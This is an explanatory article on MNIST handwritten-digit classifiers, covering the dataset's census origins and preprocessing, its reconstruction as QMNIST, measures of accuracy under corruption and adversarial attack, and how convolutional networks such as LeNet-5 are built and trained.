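# Handwritten-digit classifiers trained on MNIST: how they are built and where they fail

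## The task, and how success and failure are measured

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a classifier trained on it is a program that takes one such image and returns a digit from 0 to 9. The name is short for "Modified NIST", after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which gathered the handwriting. Machine-learning researchers have compared their methods on these images since the mid-1990s. More recently, MNIST has also become a standard test case for robustness, meaning how reliably a classifier still gives the right answer when images differ from the ones it was trained on.

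The classifier receives each image as a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel in a 28-by-28 grid. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides downloadable files that store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255 (full ink). Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The classifier then computes a score for each of the ten digits and outputs the digit with the highest score. It cannot reject an image, so it assigns a digit even to a picture of a shoe.

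A classifier learns from images labelled with the correct digit, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. MNIST has a training set of 60,000 labelled images and a test set of 10,000 more for measuring the result. The two are separate because a program that simply stored the training images would score perfectly on them but might be useless on new ones. LeCun and colleagues also made sure that nobody's handwriting appears in both sets.

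The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of images. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. A classifier that makes 100 mistakes on the 10,000 unmodified test images has an error rate of 1% and a clean accuracy of 99%.

That figure is approximate, because another 10,000 digits would have given a slightly different count. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) uses the textbook 95% confidence margin for an error rate ν measured on n images, which is about 2 × √(ν(1 − ν)/n). For a 1% error rate on MNIST, the margin is 0.2 percentage points, or 100 mistakes give or take 20. Comparing two classifiers on the same images can detect much smaller differences, because only the images that exactly one of them gets wrong matter. If one classifier misses four images that the other gets right, and the reverse never happens, we can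 call it worse with 95% confidence.

Both calculations assume that researchers use the test set once, but hundreds of publications have reported results on this one. Yadav and Bottou could check whether this reuse had inflated scores because they reconstructed 50,000 test images that MNIST's creators had never distributed. An early convolutional network (a type that slides small learned filters across the image) had an error rate of 0.82% on the familiar test set and 1.08% on the restored images. The two figures' margins of error just overlap. Published error rates may therefore be a little too low, but not by enough to change the overall conclusions.

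### Why robustness researchers use digits

The most obvious reason to use MNIST is speed. Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, compares it to the fruit fly in genetics because a strong classifier takes a few dozen lines of code and less than a minute to train. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that more than 50 passes through the training set usually take no more than a few minutes on a single consumer graphics card. This speed is especially useful in robustness research. To check whether their attack was missing something, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around a single image.

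People also agree with most of the labels, so a classifier's mistakes can usually be judged against a clear right answer. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to pick out the 100 most suspicious labels in the MNIST test set and showed each image to five people. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it, and found 15 wrong labels. That is 0.15% of the test set, the lowest rate among the ten datasets they examined; the rate for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 5.83%. The true number for MNIST may be higher, because they did not recheck the other 9,900 images. A classifier with an error rate of 0.5% makes 50 mistakes on the test set, and as many as 15 of them could be due to the wrong labels already found.

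Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, compared MNIST's labels with human judgments on about 3,000 images, chosen to include far more difficult digits than a random sample would. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. They agreed completely on 60% of the images. On most of the rest, the majority agreed with the original label, and the majority answer differed from it in only about 3% of cases. Some of those cases can't be cleanly resolved, because an MNIST label records the digit the writer meant, so a 7 that most readers take for a 1 is still labeled correctly as a 7.

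MNIST is also attractive because a researcher can inspect the classifier's entire input, which is only 784 numbers. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that single pixels are typically either completely black or completely white, so a patch of grey in the background is easy to spot. This property also makes MNIST unusual. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives an early warning that rounding every pixel to black or white gives an ordinary network much of the resistance to adversarial changes that elaborate training provides, and that this does not work on harder datasets.

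According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), many convolutional networks now easily get below 0.5% error on MNIST, and researchers widely regard the dataset as too easy for that reason. This is useful for studying robustness, because if a network gets 99% of unaltered digits right and then fails on altered ones, the alteration almost certainly caused the errors. The inference is weaker on ImageNet, where ResNet-50, a standard network, gets 23.9% of unaltered images wrong in the tests reported in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019).

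### Three questions about failure

Clean accuracy measures only how often a classifier correctly labels new images made in the same way as the training images. A classifier can have high clean accuracy and still be fragile in at least two ways, which need separate measurements.

One test of a classifier is its accuracy on images altered by corruptions, which are ordinary changes such as noise, blur, a tilt of the page or a shift to one side. Nobody designs a corruption with a particular classifier in mind, so the natural measure is the mean accuracy on test images across a range of corruptions. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) uses 15, each at a strength that leaves the digit readable to a person. A plain convolutional network fell from 99.22% on clean images to an average of 91.21% on corrupted ones, making about eleven times as many mistakes. Its accuracy varied widely between corruptions,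 with 98.26% under one kind of random noise and 56.33% when the digit was moved away from the centre.

Networks in such tests are usually trained on clean images only, because a network trained on a corruption soon learns to handle it, and the test then measures very little. *RECAP* (2026) and *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) both follow this rule when comparing new kinds of classifier with standard networks. Scores labelled MNIST-C may not be comparable, because *RECAP* uses that name for a different set of images, with 15 corruptions, including snow, frost and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

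An adversarial example is an image that somebody has changed on purpose to make the classifier fail. The average failure rate over random changes is the wrong measure of how well a classifier withstands such images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain why with a small calculation in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million trials has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will probably conclude that the system never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it at once.

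The measure is therefore a worst case, taken separately for each image. The tester fixes a set of allowed changes, and the classifier gets credit for an image only if its answer stays correct under every one of them. If f(x) stands for the classifier's answer on image x, y for the true digit and δ for a change to the pixels, the three quantities look like this:

- **Clean accuracy:** the share of test images with f(x) = y.
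- **Accuracy under corruption:** the share with f(c(x)) = y, averaged over a list of corruptions c.
- **Accuracy under attack:** the share with f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ.

Carlini and colleagues give three motives for studying worst-case changes to an input: stopping real attackers, finding rare failures before they occur by chance, and measuring how far machines remain from people, who are seldom fooled by such changes. The first motive hardly applies to a classifier trained on MNIST, which protects nothing of value. They still insist that a tester specify the imagined attacker's goal, knowledge and powers, because otherwise a claim of robustness cannot be refuted. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Testers normally assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is known.

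A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist deliberate changes to images, and it stayed more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. When Mu and Gilmer tested a network trained by that method on their 15 ordinary corruptions, it averaged 80.06%, compared with 91.21% for the plain network. On clean images, the two networks' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

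### How large is a change?

"Every allowed change" needs a limit, or the attacker could simply paint over the digit. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε): the largest change an attack may make. Stating it requires a way of measuring change, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in wide use. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change to each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that changed at all, by however little. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count where it was, but the name has stuck.)

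If a four-pixel image with the values (0, 0, 1, 1) is changed to (0.3, 0, 1, 0.7), the first pixel goes up by 0.3, the last goes down by 0.3, and the middle two stay the same. The L-infinity size of the change is 0.3. The L2 size is √(0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.42. The L0 size is 2.

On a full MNIST image the three can diverge enormously:

| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from background to full ink | 1 | 1 | 1 |
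| All 784 pixels change by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 784 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.036 | 0.036 | about 1 | 784 |

An attack budget can be interpreted only if the norm is known. An L-infinity budget of 0.3, the common choice for MNIST, lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3, which is too little to turn a background pixel into ink. An L0 budget of 1 lets the attacker turn one background pixel into ink but change no other pixel. A network that resists attacks in one norm may not resist them in another. Schott and colleagues found that the network of Mądry and colleagues, trained against L-infinity changes, could be fooled by L2 and L0 changes as small as those that fool an undefended network.

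None of the three norms matches human perception, as Carlini and Wagner admit. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable to a reader, but it changes many pixels along the edges of the strokes, some of them from black to white, so it counts as large in every norm. The opposite mismatch is a more serious problem, because the method assumes that a change within the budget leaves the true digit the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes changes to MNIST images that stay within the budget but lead people to read a different digit. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms as precise enough to test, and argue that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too.

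Even with the norm and the budget fixed, testers cannot try every allowed change, so they run the strongest attacks they have and measure the share of images the network still classifies correctly. This share, called robust accuracy, is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might cause more errors. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), for example, an undefended network classified 98.4% of the first 500 test images correctly. With an L2 budget of 1.0, one well-known attack reduced its accuracy on the same images to 58.6%, and another reduced it to 47.2%. Running only the weaker attack would have overstated the network's robustness by more than eleven points.

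The choice of budget can also decide which classifier does better. Schott and colleagues compared the network of Mądry and colleagues with their own, which rounds each pixel to black or white and then checks which digit it can best redraw. The Mądry network did better at a budget of 0.3 but worse at 0.35. One remedy is to report the average or median size of the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, instead of fixing a budget. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports these sizes for 500 MNIST digits, and they are much larger than for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

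## Where the digit images come from and how they were processed

The digits in MNIST come from an attempt to automate the US census. Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) recount in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* that Census Bureau staff had been hearing for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting. In the late 1980s the Bureau enlisted a group at NIST to help test such claims. The tests needed handwriting from many people, which NIST collected on a one-page form. According to NIST, the form had 28 boxes for numbers, holding 130 digits in all, plus boxes for the lowercase alphabet, the uppercase alphabet and a paragraph of text.

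### Two groups of writers

Two very different groups filled in the form. One was the Census Bureau's permanent field staff, of whom 2,100 out of 3,400 returned it as part of the 1990 census. The other was 500 maths and science students at a high school, who did it as a short exercise in class. A program then cut the scanned pages into single characters. NIST released the census workers' characters as Special Database 3 and the students' as Special Database 7, also called Test Data 1. (The MNIST download page calls the students' set SD-1, which is really NIST's name for the scans of the census workers' full pages.)

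In 1992 NIST and the Census Bureau ran a contest with these images. Entrants could train on the census workers' labelled characters, and later had to classify the students' characters without labels. Twenty-six organisations sent back results. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, report that competitors had achieved error rates below 1% on census digits held back from training, but did "much worse" on the students' digits.

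The contest results give only a rough idea of how much worse, because entrants could train on any data they liked. The best system misread 1.6% of the students' digits, NIST counted another 21 systems with error rates between 3.2% and 5.1%, and the worst misread more than 20%. The students' digits were legible, since a person who read 10,000 of them at about two per second got only 1.57% wrong.

Patrick Grother of NIST ran a more controlled comparison, which appears in the report by Wilkinson and colleagues. Grother used one classifier throughout, a nearest-neighbour method that labels a new image by comparing it with stored training images and letting the closest ones count most. It learned from 450 writers in one group, and Grother then tested it on other writers from the same group and on writers from the other group. These were the error rates:

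| Trained on | Tested on census workers | Tested on students |
|---|---|---|
| 450 census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| 450 students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A classifier trained on the census workers' digits made four times as many mistakes on the students' digits as on the census workers'. One trained on the students did about equally well on both groups, which suggests that the students' digits included most of the shapes the census workers used, and more. Grother (1993) also reports in *Cross-validation comparison of NIST OCR databases* that classifiers built outside NIST showed the same effect, and that the students' images varied 11% more.

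This is an early, well-measured case of distribution shift, a difference between the training images and those a classifier is later used on. The cause is less certain. LeCun and colleagues attribute the shift to the writers, and there is some evidence for that. Many more students than census workers wrote a 7 with a bar through it, in the European way, and when the Kodak team added crossed sevens to its training data, its error rate fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. Wilkinson and colleagues also suspect that the census workers took more care, because those who returned the form were probably the more motivated ones.

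But the program that extracted digits from the pages had also changed. Each set of 500 forms held 65,000 digits. An older version recovered 53,449 from the census forms in Grother's comparison, and a newer version recovered 58,646 from the students' forms. The older version failed mainly on digits that touched or overlapped. If such digits tend to be odd in other ways, the census set looks clean partly because the program left them out.

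The results for capital letters don't fit the simple explanation either. Classifiers trained on one group's capitals and tested on the other's had error rates of 19.4% in one direction and 19.3% in the other, so neither group's letters included the full variety of the other's. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that nobody has proved that the writers are the cause.

### Mixing the two sets

LeCun and colleagues, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, removed the shift by mixing the two groups. They accepted that such a mismatch could occur in a real application, but objected that it spoiled the experiments they wanted to run. Their methods adjusted a classifier's capacity (roughly, how many internal numbers it can tune) to the amount and complexity of the training data, and that adjustment makes little sense if the test images come from a different source.

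MNIST's creators first divided the 500 students into two groups of 250, which gave nearly 30,000 digits for training and nearly 30,000 for testing. They then added census workers' digits to bring each set to 60,000, starting from the first image in NIST's sequence for the training set and from image 35,000 for the test set. They used only 10,000 of the test images. According to Yadav and Bottou, MNIST already existed when Bottou joined the work in the summer of 1994.

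According to the download page, the training set contains digits from about 250 writers, but that figure can only cover the students. At an average of 107 digits per form, the 30,950 census digits in the training set must come from roughly 290 more people.

Mixing the two groups' digits made MNIST a fair test of learning methods but narrowed what it measures. A low error rate on MNIST shows that a classifier can read digits from new writers in the same two groups, but not that it could have read the students' digits after training only on the census workers', as the 1992 contest required.

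### From scanned form to 28-by-28 image

NIST's images are 128 by 128 pixels, and each pixel is either black or white. The shade of the ink, the texture of the paper and any uneven lighting were therefore lost before MNIST was made.

A program first crops the image to a rectangle around the digit, then resizes it to fit a 20-by-20 box. The ratio of height to width stays the same, so a digit 60 pixels tall and 30 wide becomes 20 tall and 10 wide. Yadav and Bottou found the resizing method in an old code library called Lush. The method calculates exactly how much of each new pixel the old black pixels cover. In this example, each new pixel replaces a block of nine old ones. If six of the nine are black, the new pixel's value is two-thirds of the maximum, or 170 on the scale from 0 to 255.

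The grey in MNIST comes from resizing the images. A new pixel wholly inside a stroke comes out dark and one wholly in the background comes out empty, so grey appears mainly where the edge of a stroke crosses a pixel.

The last step puts the small image into a 28-by-28 grid so that the digit's centre of mass falls in the middle. The centre of mass is the average position of the ink, with darker pixels counting for more. If p is the value of a pixel in column x, the horizontal centre is

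x̄ = Σ(x · p) / Σp

and the same formula with rows gives the vertical centre. The program then shifts the digit by a whole number of pixels. A 7 has much of its ink in the top bar, so it ends up slightly lower in the grid than it would if the program had centred the rectangle around it. Burges and Cortes had used that simpler kind of centring in an earlier version. LeCun and colleagues note that it gives lower error rates with some methods, particularly those that compare whole images, such as nearest neighbours.

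### What the processing takes away

**Size.** Most handwritten digits are taller than they are wide, so nearly all of them fill the full height of the 20-pixel box. MNIST therefore gives a classifier no training examples of digits half that height. The original size still affects the images, because *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2019) points out that rescaling digits by different factors changes the thickness of their strokes. If two people use the same pen but write at different sizes, their strokes will have different widths after rescaling.

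**Position.** Each digit's centre of mass is in nearly the same place, so a classifier can learn to rely on particular strokes appearing at particular pixels, and it will then probably make more errors when the digit moves. In the tests by Mu and Gilmer described earlier, moving the digit away from the centre greatly reduced the accuracy of a plain convolutional network, even though the design of such networks gives them some tolerance of small shifts.

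The few grey pixels in MNIST's nearly black-and-white images do little more than mark the edges of strokes. Castro and colleagues show this by enlarging each digit to four times its width and height, turning every pixel black or white at a halfway threshold, and shrinking it back to 28 by 28 pixels. The result is almost indistinguishable from the original.

Every MNIST image holds one digit that a program has already separated from the rest of the page. The research group behind MNIST had previously used digits cut automatically from handwritten zip codes. About 2% of that test set consisted of what LeCun and colleagues call "butchered" characters, with parts missing or stray ink attached. For example, the upright stroke of a 7, cut off from its bar, looked like a 1 but was labelled 7. MNIST largely avoids this problem because people checked the characters in NIST's databases. Software that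 reads multi-digit numbers must still either separate the digits or read each number whole, and *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) finds that classifiers that do well on isolated digits may do poorly on these numbers.

The processing does not correct slant, which makes the digits harder to classify. LeCun and colleagues list a nearest-neighbour classifier that misreads 5.0% of the standard test images but only 2.4% when the digits are straightened. Differences in stroke thickness and in the proportions of each digit also remain. A classifier trained on MNIST therefore learns from images that vary widely in handwriting style but very little in how the digits are framed or photographed.

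### Rebuilding MNIST from the originals

The creators' written description leaves out many details, such as how the program cropped each digit, whether it ignored stray specks and how it rounded the centre of mass. The exact code had been lost, so Yadav and Bottou worked out the missing steps by trial and error, starting from the description and the old resizing routine.

Their first version behaved much like MNIST in experiments, but they couldn't reliably pair its images with the real ones. Many digits have almost the same shape, so only the pattern of grey along the edges identifies a particular image. They found their first matches by comparing extreme cases, such as the lightest zero in each training set. They then adjusted the centring and resizing until they could reproduce the grey edges of those few digits.

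After that they could match the sets automatically. They measured the L2 distance between MNIST digits and their own, allowing for small shifts, and used a standard algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing. They used the worst matches to find remaining mistakes in the cropping, corrected them, and matched the sets again. One of the worst matches revealed that NIST's collection contains a duplicate zero, which MNIST's creators had noticed and removed. This explained a long-standing discrepancy, in which the written recipe gives one zero too many.

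The finished set, QMNIST, closely matches the original. Only 147 of the 60,000 training images are shifted, each by one pixel, because the centre of mass lay so near a pixel boundary that a tiny error changed the rounding. Once these are realigned, at least three-quarters of the training images have no pixel that differs by more than 1 on the 255-point scale, and the largest difference in any image is 3. A convolutional network did almost equally well on the standard test set whether it was trained on MNIST or QMNIST. Yadav and Bottou tuned their code only on training images, so the equally close match on the rebuilt test images is an independent check on the method.

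### What the reconstruction found

Matching the images linked each MNIST digit to NIST's records, which include the writer's identity. The two halves of the test set turned out to be very different. The first 5,001 images are students' digits, apparently picked at random from those written by the 250 students assigned to testing. The other 4,999 are consecutive images from just 48 census workers, whose digits are so clean that they contribute little to the total error. If they contributed none, an overall error rate of 1% would mean 2% on the students' digits.

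The MNIST download page wrongly describes the first 5,000 test images as the cleaner ones. Yadav and Bottou's account is more credible because they traced the images individually. The order matters to anyone who tests on only part of the set. For example, the comparison of two attacks described earlier used the first 500 test images, all of which are in students' handwriting. Results will tend to look worse on the first few hundred images than on all 10,000, and better on the last few hundred.

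The training set is also ordered. For most of its length, students' digits in random order alternate with census workers' digits in their original sequence, one writer after another. Networks usually learn from small batches of images. If a researcher takes the batches straight from the file, about half the digits in a typical batch probably come from one person. Yadav and Bottou recommend shuffling the images first.

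Yadav and Bottou also found a rounding error in the last processing step. The middle of a 28-pixel grid lies on the line between the 14th and 15th pixels, but the average centre of mass of an MNIST digit is half a pixel away from the middle. The error does no harm as long as the training and test images share it. They report that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set, but they don't say by how much. The same mismatch presumably arises when someone gives an MNIST-trained classifier new digits that a different program has centred correctly.

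A fault in the resizing code also left a faint, regular pattern in the dark areas of thick strokes. Yadav and Bottou traced it to a factor of 0.99 in the old code. The spacing of the pattern depends on the size of the input image, so they could deduce that the original program doubled the resolution of small digits before shrinking them. MNIST also has noticeably more pixels with the value 128, and fewer with the value 255, than the reconstruction does, and this difference remains unexplained. It makes fully inked areas slightly uneven, but not enough for a reader to notice.

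Yadav and Bottou conclude that a change in the data is far more dangerous than overuse of a test set. Grother's figures support this conclusion, although they come from a different classifier. The switch from digits written by census workers to digits written by students reduced accuracy far more than the switch to the restored test images did.

### Other sets in the same format

Because MNIST is so popular, researchers have many programs that sort 28-by-28 greyscale images into ten classes. Several later datasets keep this format so that those programs can run on them with little or no change.

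EMNIST (2017) extends MNIST with many more digits and with handwritten letters. It draws on Special Database 19, NIST's full collection, which contains 810,000 characters from 3,600 writers, according to Grother's *NIST Special Database 19. NIST Handprinted Forms and Characters Database*. MNIST's digits come from the same collection, so a good score on EMNIST's digits is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on handwriting gathered in some other way.

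Castro and colleagues created Morpho-MNIST to find out whether a model had learned particular features of a shape, such as slant or stroke thickness, so they needed to measure those features in each image. To measure thickness, their program enlarges the digit, makes it purely black and white, and finds the line running down the middle of each stroke. It then takes the average distance from this line to the nearest edge and doubles it. The program also measures stroke length and the digit's slant, width and height.

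The same program can make a digit's strokes about 70% thinner or twice as thick, add a local swelling, or break a stroke. Castro and colleagues modelled these changes on natural and disease-related variation in medical images. Researchers can use the altered digits to test whether a model detects abnormalities, or whether a classifier trained on ordinary digits still works on thinner ones. Other variants of MNIST rotate the digits, put them on patterned backgrounds, add noise or blur, or colour them.

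Fashion-MNIST (2017) is a harder substitute for MNIST that replaces the digits with ten types of clothing from an online shopping catalogue. An older set, notMNIST (2011), contains the letters A to J in many typefaces.

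## How a classifier is built and trained

The simplest classifier for MNIST is linear. It multiplies each pixel's value by a number called a weight and adds up the results, and it does this once for each digit with a different set of weights. If x_i is the value of pixel i, the score for digit k is

z_k = b_k + Σ (w_ki · x_i)

The bias b_k raises or lowers that digit's score by the same amount for every image. Each of the ten digits has 784 weights and one bias, so the classifier has 7,850 adjustable numbers, or parameters.

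A digit's weights form a template when arranged in a 28-by-28 grid. They are positive where ink is evidence for the digit and negative where ink is evidence against it. The template for 0 typically has negative weights in the middle, because a 0 has a hole there and many other digits have ink.

A linear classifier has to use one template for all the ways people write a digit, which is difficult because it counts each pixel separately. For example, in a two-by-two-pixel image, no linear classifier can score both diagonal strokes higher than both vertical strokes. The two diagonals together cover each pixel exactly once, as do the two verticals, so the two pairs have the same total score whatever the weights are. Linear classifiers still get about 90% of real digits right, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

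### Adding a hidden layer

A hidden layer lets a network respond to combinations of pixels. Each unit in the layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels and then applies a nonlinear function. Today this is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. A second set of weights turns the units' outputs into the ten scores.

Two hidden units are enough for the four-pixel problem. One adds the two pixels of the first diagonal, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, so its output is 1 when both pixels have ink and 0 otherwise. The other does the same for the second diagonal. The sum of the two outputs is 1 for either diagonal and 0 for either vertical. Without the ReLU, the extra layer would not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

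In a fully connected network, every unit has a weight for every value in the layer before it. An MNIST network with 300 hidden units has 238,510 parameters. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) point out in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that this design ignores the layout of the image, so training would work just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way. The network also has to learn a separate detector for each place a feature can appear, because a unit that responds to the end of a stroke in one place doesn't help when the stroke ends a few pixels away. Learning all these detectors takes a great many training images.

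### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional network applies the same filter, a small grid of weights that might measure 5 by 5, across the whole image. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, computes the weighted sum, adds a bias and applies the nonlinear function. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. If the digit moves two pixels to the right, so does the pattern in the feature map, which otherwise changes only near the edges.

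Reusing the weights keeps the number of parameters low. A 5-by-5 filter has 25 weights and a bias, so 32 filters have 832 parameters. They produce 32 feature maps of 28 by 28 values. A fully connected layer with that many outputs would need nearly 20 million parameters.

Pooling then shrinks each feature map, usually by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. This discards some information about a feature's exact position. LeCun and colleagues argue that this loss is useful. For example, the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down make a 7, even though their exact positions vary from writer to writer. Pooling also lets each filter in the next layer cover more of the image. After one round of pooling, a second 5-by-5 filter covers a 14-by-14 patch of the original image, half the image's width.

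### One image through a typical network

Mądry and colleagues used a small convolutional network whose design is common in robustness research. It has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by 2-by-2 pooling, and then a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. DeepRobust, a software library for testing attacks and defences, includes a nearly identical network and sets the filter size at 5 by 5. With filters of that size, and a border of zeros around each layer's input so that convolution does not shrink the maps, one image passes through these stages:

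| Stage | Shape of the result | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 28 × 28 × 1 | 0 |
| 32 filters, 5 × 5 | 28 × 28 × 32 | 832 |
| Pooling | 14 × 14 × 32 | 0 |
| 64 filters, 5 × 5 | 14 × 14 × 64 | 51,264 |
| Pooling | 7 × 7 × 64 | 0 |
| Fully connected layer | 1,024 | 3,212,288 |
| Output scores | 10 | 10,250 |
| **Total** | | **3,274,634** |

Each filter in the second layer covers all 32 maps from the first layer, so it has 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 weights and a bias. The fully connected layer has 98% of the network's parameters, because each of its 1,024 units has a separate weight for each of the 3,136 values that remain after the second pooling.

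That layer also limits how far a digit can shift without reducing the network's accuracy. It has separate weights for every position in the 7-by-7 grid, and neighbouring positions are four pixels apart in the original image. A one-pixel shift changes little, but a larger one moves the same features to positions whose weights were trained on different features. This probably explains much of the drop in accuracy that Mu and Gilmer measured when they moved digits away from the centre.

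### LeNet-5

LeNet-5, which LeCun and colleagues describe in the same 1998 work, has a similar design but only 60,000 trainable parameters, about 1/55 as many. Banks used it to read the amounts on cheques.

LeNet-5 takes a 32-by-32 image, made by adding a blank border to the MNIST digit. Six 5-by-5 filters produce six 28-by-28 maps, which the next layer shrinks to 14 by 14. Sixteen more filters produce 10-by-10 maps, which are then shrunk to 5 by 5. A further 120 filters each cover the full 5-by-5 area and so produce a single number each. An 84-unit layer and ten outputs follow. All but one of the sixteen filters take input from only three or four of the six earlier maps, which reduces computation and pushes the filters to learn different features because they receive different inputs.

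Several details of LeNet-5 now look unusual. It shrinks its maps by averaging each 2-by-2 block, where most later networks keep the maximum, and it uses a smooth S-shaped function instead of the ReLU. Its last layer contains a stylised, hand-drawn 7-by-12 picture of each digit. Training pushes the 84 units to reproduce the picture of the correct digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose picture is closest to their output. LeCun and colleagues expected this arrangement to reject images that are not characters better than ordinary outputs would.

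Many networks called LeNets lack these details. The one in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, has ReLUs, max pooling, ordinary output scores and 47,154 parameters. Results for "LeNet" in two papers may therefore come from quite different networks.

### From scores to a loss

Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the classifier is on a given image. Most present-day networks first turn their scores into positive numbers that add up to one, using the softmax function:

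p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

If y is the correct digit, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −ln p_y

The loss is close to zero when the classifier assigns the correct digit a probability p_y near 1, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, 1, 7 and 9, and gives an image of a 7 the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier wrongly answers 1, and the loss is −ln 0.245, or 1.41.

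Gradient descent reduces the loss by changing every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. For a weight w, the rule is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. For softmax with cross-entropy, the derivative for the score of digit k is p_k − 1 if k is the correct digit and p_k otherwise. In a linear classifier, the derivative for a weight is the score's derivative times the value of the weight's pixel, so weights for blank pixels do not change.

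To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the image has a single fully inked pixel and that there are no biases, so each score equals one weight. With η = 0.5, one step has this effect:

| Digit | Score | Softmax | Derivative | New score | New softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.667 | 0.518 |
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.378 | 0.388 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.045 | 0.094 |

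The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.95. The answer is still 1, but by a much smaller margin.

In a network with several layers, an algorithm called backpropagation finds the derivatives by starting at the loss and working back one layer at a time. A convolutional filter uses each weight at many positions, so the algorithm adds up the derivatives from all those positions. The calculation can also continue past the first layer to the pixels. Training doesn't require this step, but an attacker can use the pixel derivatives to find which pixel changes would raise the loss fastest.

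### Training on 60,000 images

Computing the exact gradient of the average loss takes all 60,000 training images at every step. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient from a single image or a small batch. Each step is less accurate, but the computer can take far more steps in the same time. The estimate is good enough because many training digits look alike.

A course page from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, gives a typical present-day recipe. A small convolutional network trains on shuffled images in batches of 128 and makes five passes through the training set, with 469 steps per pass. It then gets about 99% of the test digits right. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues updated LeNet-5 after every image and made twenty passes. They lowered the learning rate in stages from 0.0005 to 0.00001 so that later adjustments were finer. Training took two to three days on one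 200-megahertz processor.

MNIST's training file contains runs of digits written by the same person. Shuffling the images before each pass breaks up these runs, so each batch is a random sample of the whole training set.

Researchers also have to choose the learning rate, the number of passes through the training images and the size of the network. To compare settings without using the test set, they set aside some of the training images. *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* sets aside 6,000 of the 60,000.

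### Distorted copies and groups of networks

Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, each with the same label as the original. LeCun and colleagues made 540,000 copies by randomly shifting, scaling, squeezing and slanting the digits. They kept the number of training steps the same, so the network was trained on each image only about twice. The error rate still fell from 0.95% to 0.8%.

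Augmentation gives a network information that its design lacks, such as the fact that a slightly slanted 4 is still a 4. The distortions must be mild enough to leave the label correct, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Adding more kinds of distortion does not always help. *BitNetMCU with CNN* (2025), a software developer's account of fitting an MNIST network onto a tiny chip, describes adding elastic distortions, which warp an image as if it were printed on rubber. The error rate went from 0.42% to 0.49%, but this difference of seven images is too small to mean much.

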